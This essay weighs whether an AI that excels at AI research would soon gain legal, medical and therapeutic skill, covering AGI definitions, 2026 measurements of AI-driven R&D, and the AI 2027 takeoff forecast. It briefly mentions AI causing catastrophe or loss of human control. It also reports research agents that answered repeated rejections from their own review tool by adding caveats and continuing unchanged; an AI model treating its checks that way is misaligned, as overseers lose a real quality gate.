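# Does AGI require legal, medical and therapeutic skill as well as research ability?

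## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. In many forecasts of very fast AI progress, companies first build a system that can do the work of AI researchers, and that system then helps to develop the remaining abilities. People disagree about whether this route would also produce AI that is competent at law, medicine and therapy, partly because they are answering different questions.

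Suppose a company has an AI system that runs AI experiments better than any person. The system picks the questions, writes the code, starts the training jobs and interprets the results correctly. Forecasters call such a system a superhuman AI researcher, a term that leaves open whether it is good at anything else. The company then asks it to defend a man accused of fraud. The client is lying about one of the dates, a juror has stopped listening, and someone has to decide whether the client should testify. The company also asks it to treat a patient with depression who has walked out on two therapists and answers most questions with "fine". The system has never treated a patient, though it may have read every therapy manual in print.

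Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition, and no experiment can settle it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* presents several competing definitions.

How soon the system would learn to do well in court and in the consulting room is a separate, empirical question. If it fails at both at first, it or a successor it designs might succeed a month later, or success might take decades of work with real clients. Most of the evidence on AI models and on human learning bears on this question.

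The danger a system poses is also separate from its range of skills, since it could perhaps do enormous harm without learning to calm a frightened client. This distinction comes up in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 published conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about nearly all the related questions. Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, granted that AI will take a long time to replace every job, because the most conservative adopters, including those in medicine and law, set the pace. She was concerned with where the first explosive consequences would appear, and harmful uses don't need a regulator's approval.

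The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. It is consistent to believe that AGI includes therapy by definition, that research ability won't produce good therapists for twenty years, and that a system with no talent for therapy could still cause a catastrophe. People who confuse the questions tend to apply evidence to the wrong one. They conclude that AI poses little risk because a chatbot handled a counselling session badly, or that doctors are nearly obsolete because a model set a record in programming.

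### How models get their abilities

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers that produces nonsense. In pretraining, its developers have it predict the next fragment of each passage in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. To predict contracts, discharge letters and code well, the model has to learn much of the knowledge that goes into them. Most of its knowledge of law and medicine comes from this stage. But that knowledge is limited to what people wrote down, and much of what a therapist does in a session, such as choosing when to stay silent, is rarely written down.

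Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The developers set the model a task, let it make many attempts, score them, and adjust the model's numbers to make what it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. For a programming task, the model writes many versions of a program, a computer runs each one against a set of tests, and those that pass get a high score. The computer can do this day and night for a huge number of tasks, and almost nothing is lost when an attempt fails. Much the same method works in mathematics wherever a program can compare an answer with the known one or check a formal proof line by line. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward.

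It would be hard to write a program that scores the defence in the fraud trial. The verdict can't serve as the score, because it depends on the evidence and the jury as well as on the quality of the defence. For the depressed patient, the score would arrive weeks or months late and would be noisy, because people recover and relapse for reasons unrelated to their therapist. Nor could anyone let a model fail with thousands of real patients to find out what works. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, treats this as a separate obstacle. He asks how serious the consequences of an error in a field would be, as well as how easily developers can collect data there.

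As substitutes, developers can pay lawyers to grade answers or have another model grade them against a checklist. But the training then pushes the model towards whatever the grader likes, and a grader who reads a transcript can't see whether the patient got better. So the difference between code and care is large, but it is one of degree.

If good rewards for advice and care stay scarce, a system might still acquire the skills in other ways, such as transfer, which is improvement in one task caused by learning another. A model that trained only on Python and also became better at Java would show transfer between similar skills. If it also became better at taking a patient's history, that would be far transfer, between fields with little in common. Cotra asked how well training on games, code and simulations would carry over to messier tasks such as booking flights. Narayanan agreed that this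 was the right thing to watch and said that significant carry-over would count against his own view. A separate section covers the experiments on transfer.

A system might also need very little practice. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt. A teenager learns to drive in dozens of hours, while developers of self-driving cars have collected millions of miles of driving and simulated many more. A system as sample-efficient as the teenager could perhaps learn courtroom work from a handful of trials, in which case the shortage of rewards would matter much less.

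An AI system might also learn a job by doing it. This is called continual learning, and it means lasting improvement from experience without a separate training run. A junior doctor who has spent six months on a ward knows which consultant wants a phone call at night and which nurse is usually right about a deteriorating patient. A standard language model has the same parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, after six hundred conversations as it had after the first. Developers partly make up for this by letting the model keep notes and reread them, which helps in roughly the way a good handover file helps a temporary doctor.

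### How much AI research AI systems did by late 2026

Based on the published evidence, the system in the opening case did not exist by November 2026. Some parts existed, but estimates of how much depend a good deal on who measured and what they counted.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. By OpenAI's own measurements, its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to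 eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's target for a full automated AI researcher is March 2028.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also measured itself on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and found that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" here means that a person gives the model a broad instruction and keeps watch while the model does most of the task itself, whereas a person who leads research ordinarily chooses its direction. Anthropic found full autonomy in none of the work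 it measured. The rise within six months is striking, even if one discounts the level because the company was grading its own product.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the benchmark capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but warned that this share was uncertain. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training. The size of the speed-up is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending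 on how one analyses the benchmarks, that it drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other developers, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

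Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The models, meanwhile, were improving about twice as fast. Informal polls tend to overstate gains, which may explain part of the gap. Another part is probably that research happens in steps, and speeding up one leaves people waiting on the next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the constraint inside the company by June. Human review could become a similar constraint in a law firm or a hospital.

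Most tests of research ability have a checkable answer. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from roughly 20% success on it in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. The most informative test for this question has no answer key and came from researchers outside the big AI companies. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a model for tabular data is facing data unlike what it learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and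 additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly everything that broke, but they lacked judgement about the research. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. When their own review tool repeatedly rejected the drafts, they added caveats and carried on in the same direction.

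Two papers is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The result also suits the view of AI progress held by Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper. However, the rejections were not close, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, failed in much the same ways when one experiment was repeated with it. The models date from the middle of 2026, so stronger ones may already do better.

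The runs are also a good example of jagged capability, where a system is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. One agent worked out that four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and fixed them. Yet both agents submitted papers that ran onto a tenth page, past the nine-page limit.

These measurements are compatible because they cover different kinds of work. OpenAI counted well-defined tasks, Anthropic counted supervised work, and Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI a whole question to pursue without human guidance. Together they suggest that the distinction between work a program can check and work it can't, which seemed to separate code from therapy, also applies within AI research, where no test suite covers choosing a hypothesis worth six days or recognizing that an approach has failed.

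### Three positions

Some forecasters think research ability will soon bring the other skills, because a system that masters AI research can build AI that learns quickly and broadly enough to pick up law, medicine and therapy with little practice. Cotra worried that companies are heading straight for this kind of AI, a very general system that learns new tasks from very few examples, and that they may get there almost entirely through internal use and simulation.

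Others, such as Narayanan, argue that learning professional skills "will often need to happen within real organizations doing real tasks".

An intermediate group regards AI research as a broad job. In their view, a system that had mastered all of it would already have much of the judgement that other professions require, but law, medicine and therapy would still be later targets, each needing separate work.

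## What definitions of AGI say about professional skills

A hypothetical system could be slightly more advanced than the one in the opening case. It is superhuman at AI research and gets excellent marks on written law exams, but it has never argued a case in court. It is poor at therapy, and most patients who try it stop after a session or two. Its developers have found that it can learn a new field in about a month.

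The people who write definitions of AGI count very different things, and they would disagree about this system.

### Definitions that count work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that drafts pleadings for a lawyer to correct isn't highly autonomous. But because the charter requires only "most" work, and therapists do a small share of any country's paid work, a system could be very bad at therapy and still qualify. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reads the charter more strictly, as requiring that employers would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job.

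Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to using economic value as the measure. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, she argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. Therapy, for example, contributes less to total economic value in a country that pays its therapists badly, although the work is no easier.

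Other definitions of this type allow fewer gaps in skill. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, requires a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing, uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last for months. It lists legal analysis, as well as clinical diagnosis and advising, among the tasks such a system could automate.

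The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids the word AGI and defines a series of milestones instead. One is the superhuman AI researcher. A later one is top-expert-dominating AI, which Todd summarizes as AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The definitions don't specify how long it would take to get from one to the other, and much of the disagreement about professional skills is about that step.

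### Ten abilities and no clients

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) deliberately left out jobs. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on more than a century of test results. Their version has ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing new memories, retrieving old ones, vision, hearing and speed.

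Each ability is worth up to 10% of the total, and the smaller tests within it are worth a few percentage points each. Science, for instance, is worth 2%. A system earns all of it by getting top marks in any two of physics, chemistry and biology in the Advanced Placement exams, which able American school pupils take, provided it hasn't memorized the answers. A system that scores 100% overall counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues showed no later score, so the 57% is weak evidence about current models.

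None of the ten abilities has a test that involves a client. Recognizing emotions in faces comes under image captioning. The closest test is a set of questions on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In one example, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, a shopper picks it up and walks to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. These questions count for 2% of the total score, and GPT-5 got the full 2%. Therapists need theory of mind, but a system could answer all these questions correctly without knowing how to respond to a patient who keeps saying "fine".

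The memory tests are closer to professional work. They include recalling what someone discussed yesterday and applying a person's preferences later without a reminder. Therapists need this kind of memory to continue a course of treatment from week to week.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that they measure cognitive abilities and leave out specialized know-how with economic value, and they don't offer the score as a prediction of which jobs AI will take over. They also warn that reasoning tests, which predict well how a person will do on other cognitive tests, may not do so for an AI system. The same warning applies to law exams. A law school can infer a good deal from a graduate's marks because people with high marks tend to have other useful abilities, but nobody can assume the same of a language model.

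Like the AI Futures Project, they give research its own category. "Recursive AI" can carry out all AI research and development without human input, and it may arrive before or after AGI.

### Levels of skill and speed of learning

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework has five levels of AGI, based on how a system compares with people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and judging one's own work. "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI matches the median skilled person, "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile of skilled people, and the top level outperforms all of them. Above the "emerging" level, an AI therapist would therefore be compared with working therapists, but the phrase "a wide range" leaves open whether therapy must be among the tasks. According to Todd, the framework's 2025 update still placed the models of the time at "emerging".

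The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 measuring intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency. Roughly, this is how little experience a system needs to learn new tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start and how unfamiliar the tasks are. If two trainee therapists start with the same knowledge and become equally skilled, one after 200 sessions and the other after 2,000, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

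Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They distinguish between AI that can do tasks from the start and AI that can learn to do them, and they want the field to aim for the latter. They define superhuman adaptable intelligence as AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

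Goldfeder and colleagues refuse to call this general intelligence because they don't think people are general either. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is still bad at chess compared with a program that isn't hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that real people can do only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. They expect specialized AI systems to outperform general ones too, which implies that nobody should expect one model to be both the best barrister and the best therapist.

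### One system under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the system described at the start, with its superhuman research, its law examinations and its unhappy patients.

| Definition | Does the system count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not yet | AI research is a small part of paid work, and passing examinations isn't paid work at all |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | Its therapy alone rules it out |
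| METR | Not yet | It has shown expert work in only one field |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | No | The best therapists are far better, though it does count as a superhuman AI researcher |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Possibly | Courts and patients don't come up, but it could lose marks on hearing or speed |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Yes, at "emerging" | A higher level depends on how well it does the many tasks nobody has mentioned |
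| Chollet's efficiency | No yes or no | He proposed a scale, and its place on the scale depends on how much practice fits into the month |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Perhaps | It qualifies if learning takes it past people in any field they can work in |

Some of these results are odd. Under the ten-ability definition, the system could fail to qualify as AGI because it draws circles with a mouse too slowly, which is one of the speed tests, but its failures with patients would not directly count against it.

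Definitions that allow some gaps, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which says "most", allow for poor therapy skills only if the weakness is isolated, and it may not be. If patients leave because the system can't tell when someone is upset or holding something back, it will probably also struggle with teaching, negotiation, management and much of a lawyer's work. Together, those jobs are a large share of the economy. So of two systems with equally bad results in therapy, one could meet the charter's definition and the other fail it, depending on the cause of those results.

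The month of learning makes the biggest difference. If the claim is true, copies of the software could study a hundred occupations at once, and "not yet" in the table might become "yes" within weeks. However, a month could contain a few dozen practice sessions or several million simulated ones. Goldfeder and colleagues measure speed, so the system would do well by their measure either way. A system that needed millions of sessions would do badly on Chollet's measure, which takes account of experience.

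Defining AGI by speed of learning doesn't avoid the difficulty of testing professional skill. Goldfeder and colleagues object that definitions based on performance require an endless list of benchmarks, and they consider speed of learning easier to measure. That may be true of chess, but to find out whether a system can learn therapy in a month, someone has to judge its therapy at the end of the month, which takes patients and time.

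### The claims of 2026 that AGI had arrived

In early 2026, a growing number of people on X claimed that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 were already AGI. Todd disagreed because he was comparing AI with people across nearly all cognitive tasks. He wrote that the models could finish programming jobs of several hours, but that almost anyone was better at organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or at running a vending machine while someone tried to scam them. His examples are now old by the field's standards, but like legal work, these tasks go on for weeks and involve people who want different things.

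Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, his standard was an agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

The bigger dispute began on September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI itself made no official claim, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). When a reporter asked about one, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).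 Huang then announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test.

Brockman had come closer to a definition of AGI earlier in the year, when he put himself at "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI's abilities to remain uneven, but with a minimum level that would let it do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer. At the Astra briefing he again stressed the model's ability to operate a computer. This standard includes tasks such as formatting a contract, but not sitting beside the client.

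His critics used other standards. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, took AGI to mean all human cognitive capabilities, and told Information Age he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle test that Brockman had cited, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, judged models by how they learn. He thought a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the whole internet first.

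Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago. He separates generality from level of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general although they could barely put a sentence together. In his view, the system in the example would clearly be AGI because it can attempt therapy, and doing it badly only means that its level of skill is low.

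Hardly anyone argued from OpenAI's charter, and OpenAI didn't either. The company's GDPval test uses tasks from 44 occupations, but OpenAI left it out of the launch materials for Astra, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. The omission proves little, because even a high score would cover one-off tasks and not whole jobs. But Astra ranked lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a version of GDPval run independently by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

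Under an earlier agreement, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have stopped once OpenAI reached AGI. Their 2023 contract reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. The terms they agreed in April 2026 continue the payments through 2030 regardless of technological progress. A profit threshold would have been a poor guide to professional skill. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent.

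### Whether the word still helps

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and the worked example gives him some support. The same system is AGI under one definition, is not under another and may be under a third, so people who use the word without defining it tell their listeners very little. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter from November 2026, uses more precise terms, treating superintelligent AI researchers and AI capable of all remote work as separate things that might arrive within a year.

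Todd also prefers precise terms where possible, but he gives the best reason for keeping the word "AGI". He argues that the human level is a natural place to draw a line because AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive. AI that can do almost everything people can do would be more like a huge addition to the workforce, and it could bring explosive economic growth or cause humans to lose control. People who hear that AGI is already here but see life go on much as before may conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

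Todd is probably right that such a threshold exists, but it is a threshold for AI that can do nearly everything. He also thinks that AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and that fully general AI might follow soon after. Anyone asking whether the first kind of AI leads to the second needs separate names for them. The newer terms are imprecise too. "Virtually all cognitive tasks" is hardly more exact than "most", and Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify which tasks are useful enough to count.

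A definition can show whether two people disagree. In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Earlier that year, Todd had given about 25% to AI that can automate AI research before 2029. If Legg means AI with the whole range of human abilities, he seems to consider that far more likely than Todd considers the automation of a single profession. Some of the difference may be real disagreement, and some may come from the months between the two forecasts. But if Legg means a system that matches the median skilled person at a wide range of tasks, as in the DeepMind levels he co-wrote, it could arrive without being able to replace the best researchers at an AI company, and the two forecasts would be compatible.

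People who agreed on a definition of AGI still wouldn't know whether a system that fails to keep its patients could learn to keep them within a month. That depends on how the system would learn and what it could practise on.

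## The view that research ability soon brings the other skills

People who expect research ability to bring the other skills usually imagine a superhuman AI researcher designing a successor that can do therapy, rather than learning to do it itself. On this view, if a system does badly with patients but is the world's best designer of AI systems, its trouble with patients is an engineering problem that it can solve quickly.

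The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument runs in the opposite direction from the view in this section. He started with a machine already better than people at everything, including law and therapy, and concluded that it would be good at designing machines. He didn't show that a machine good only at design would become good at everything else.

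In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that companies need to automate only AI research, not everything. He thought the obstacles sceptics point to, such as clumsy robots and slow laboratory work in biology, didn't matter at the start, because AI researchers can do their whole job on computers. A company with enormous numbers of automated researchers might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, and the far more capable systems that resulted could deal with robotics. By the same reasoning, therapeutic skill could also come later.

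In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. If the growth rate keeps rising, growth can mathematically become infinite in a finite time. Real systems usually run into friction long before that, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where it would begin for automated AI research.

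### The steps in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain this estimate in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. They divided the route into steps, guessed how long human researchers would need for each one without help from AI, and estimated how much AI would speed up the research.

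| Milestone | What the system does better than the best person | Speed-up of AI research | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The programming in AI research | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of an AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | The same job, by a vast margin | 250 times | 95 years |
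| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, by a vast margin | 2,000 times | Not applicable |

Skill in law, medicine or therapy doesn't count towards any milestone before superintelligence, although Kokotajlo and Lifland expect other abilities to improve along the way, with varying lags. A superintelligence has to exceed the best lawyer, doctor or therapist by twice the margin by which that person exceeds the median member of their profession.

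Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the last step in "jumps", where one jump is the distance from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. They thought the system would need a bit less than one jump to get far enough ahead in AI research, because it had to beat the whole field and not just one company's staff. They thought it would need about half a jump to extend its ability from AI research to every other cognitive task, including everything that lawyers, doctors and therapists can do and an AI researcher can't.

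They justified this in one sentence, writing that once an AI is extremely good at AI research, many of its skills will transfer, so it won't have to be much more capable to generalize to all fields, especially if its training environments teach general skills.

A reader objected online that this was very little argument for such an important step. One AI 2027 author agreed that they hadn't justified it thoroughly, said they hadn't got round to it, and gave two basic arguments. The first is that becoming fully superhuman at long, varied work seems to require agency skills that should transfer fairly well. The second is that an AI with superhuman sample efficiency could pick up the knowledge it needs for a new task very quickly.

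### Whether agency carries over

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview from early 2026, Lifland described long-horizon agency as the ability to make progress on tasks that take many steps. It includes reliably noticing and correcting mistakes, breaking a problem down, judging whether an approach is working and switching approaches. He thinks there are fewer new skills to learn between a hundred-year task and a five-hundred-year task than between a one-minute task and a five-minute one. Short tasks differ in the knowledge they require, whereas anyone who can keep a hundred-year project on course already has most of the skills needed for a longer one.

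This argument is stronger than its brief treatment in the forecast suggests. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research failed largely because they lacked these skills, and a system that had mastered AI research would have them. It would be strange if such a system could tell within a day that an experiment wasn't working but continued a failing treatment for months.

It would be less strange for an AI to notice failure in research but not in therapy if noticing failure depended on knowing the field. A researcher on the wrong track often gets a number that is worse than expected. A therapist whose patient answers every question with "fine" has no such number, and has to know how this patient sounds when things really are fine. Some of what looks like general agency may therefore be knowledge of patients. In that case, the agency argument is incomplete without the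 argument about sample efficiency.

The agency argument also depends on AI research being varied enough to develop the other skills. Human researchers have to persuade sceptical managers and calm colleagues whose project has been cancelled, and this is the part of the job that most resembles therapy. Automating the laboratory might remove it, because the automated researchers in the forecast are mostly copies of one another. They could become superb at AI research without ever dealing with someone who is frightened, bored or lying.

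Kokotajlo and Lifland gave only a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. One way this could happen, they wrote, is that the two jobs share the same agency skills and differ only in the knowledge they require. Programming and AI research are much closer to each other than research and therapy are, since they happen in the same company on the same machines. If transfer probably won't close the gap between programming and research at once, it is unlikely to close the gap between research and therapy at once. The forecast is consistent with this, since half a jump still represents many years of human research. But it means that even on its holders' own numbers, the view relies on fast research as well as on transfer.

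### Whether the researcher would learn efficiently

An AI that needed no more examples than a trainee barrister does could learn legal, medical and therapeutic skills from the limited records that exist. Ten thousand copies of it could also each see a patient and pool what they learned, whereas human therapists pass on little of what they learn from each patient.

Kokotajlo made a similar point in December 2025, in the post that introduced the AI Futures Project's successor model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). He named continual learning and data efficiency (his term for sample efficiency) as the two limitations of current AI he found especially plausible. But he wasn't sure that automating AI research required overcoming either. He thought much larger versions of current systems, trained on far more varied tasks, might be enough, and that learning from all the working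 agents might make up for learning inefficiently from each example. He expected breakthroughs on both soon after AI had dramatically accelerated research.

If he is right, a superhuman AI researcher might itself be a slow learner. It would then have to invent sample efficiency, which adds a step to the argument. Human-level sample efficiency is at least possible, because people have it. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered a similar obstacle between coding and research, gave it a 30% chance, and guessed that human researchers would take years, but not decades, to overcome it. However, people still take years to become good therapists, so the argument requires AI to be much more sample-efficient than people or to get much more practice in parallel.

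Sample efficiency also reduces only the number of examples a learner needs, not the time each one takes, which can be long. Suppose a course of therapy lasts four months, and the system needs one round with patients to find its weaknesses and another to check that it has improved. The two rounds take eight months, however many copies of the system take part. That would still be very fast compared with a human career, and a defender of the view could reasonably call it "soon", but it is longer than the few weeks that the forecast's median implies.

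### Researchers who build the training

Automated researchers could also create the practice material. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought better practice material was the most likely way to get from the coder to the researcher. They gave a 55% chance that the coder would fall short because it hadn't learned the necessary skills in its training environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and gets scores. The remedy would be better environments, in which the model might manage a team of coders or predict the result of an experiment before it runs. They guessed that human engineers would need one to four years for this if the new training took no more computing power than the old. Automated engineers could presumably do it much faster. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI is already creating or curating better training data for its successors.

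For therapy, the automated researchers might write a hundred thousand simulated patients, each with a history, a reason for leaving their last therapist, and something they don't mention until several sessions in. For law, they could simulate a fraud trial thousands of times, varying how the jurors react. The researchers wouldn't have to be good therapists or barristers themselves. A defender of the forecast pointed out in the online discussion that human AI researchers don't need to be superhuman writers to improve a model's creative writing, and the programmers who built the best chess engines couldn't have beaten a grandmaster.

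But those programmers always knew who had won. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that it is hard to get "ground truth", a reliable record of the right answer, even for research tasks, and that this could be a "huge conceptual blocker". They reply that many programming tasks have the same problem, since no test can fully check whether code is clean, secure and faithful to what a manager wanted. By this point in their forecast AI has mastered such tasks anyway, so they suggest that the same methods might work again with some tinkering.

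That is a fair reply for AI research, but in therapy the methods would also have to produce simulated patients who respond as real ones do. If they don't, the training scores will keep rising, but the system will only be getting better at treating simulated patients. A few hundred good records of real treatment might be enough to correct the simulation, in which case this could be the fastest route. Critics of the view think that the necessary data doesn't exist and that only practice can produce it.

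Kokotajlo and Lifland's reasoning partly supports the critics. Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, had argued that AI research requires such broad abilities that it might be automated only after ordinary work. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed about the breadth but expected research to be automated early, because companies have a strong incentive to automate it, it relies on cognitive skills, and data about it is easy to get. AI companies constantly produce records of their own research but have very few records of therapy, so the availability of data is also a reason to expect therapy to be automated later.

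### How 95 years become eight weeks

The forecast gives the delay a size. The last step has a median of 95 human-only years, and the speed-up is 250 times at its start and 2,000 times at its end. At a constant speed-up, the calculation would be:

- 95 ÷ 250 = 0.38 years, or about four and a half months
- 95 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0475 years, or about 17 days

The true figure lies in between because the speed-up rises as the work proceeds. Kokotajlo and Lifland modelled this rise as exponential. If the speed-up grows by the same ratio over each equal share of the work, the work takes 95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) ÷ ln 8 = 0.16 years, or about eight weeks. The median in their simulation is also about eight weeks.

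They put an 80% interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years around the 95, and the same division gives wildly different answers across it.

| Human-only time | At 250 times | At 2,000 times | With a rising speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 years | 3.5 days | 10.5 hours | 1.5 days |
| 95 years | 4.5 months | 17 days | 8 weeks |
| 1,000,000 years | 4,000 years | 500 years | About 1,700 years |

The full simulation, which varies several inputs at once, has an 80% interval of about four days to more than a hundred years, so the median alone does not show how uncertain the forecast is.

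The interval is so wide because Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that equal gains in ability require the total stock of past research to grow by the same ratio. In their central case, people need 10 years of research to build an AI equal to a company's median researcher and 5 more to match its best, so the stock grows by half, from 10 to 15. The next jump is twice as large, so the stock has to grow by half twice over, to about 34, which takes another 19 years. The last jump is one and a half times as large as that one, after some rounding up, so the stock has to grow by half three times over, to about 114. That takes 80 more years, close to the median of 95 years that they got by varying the inputs.

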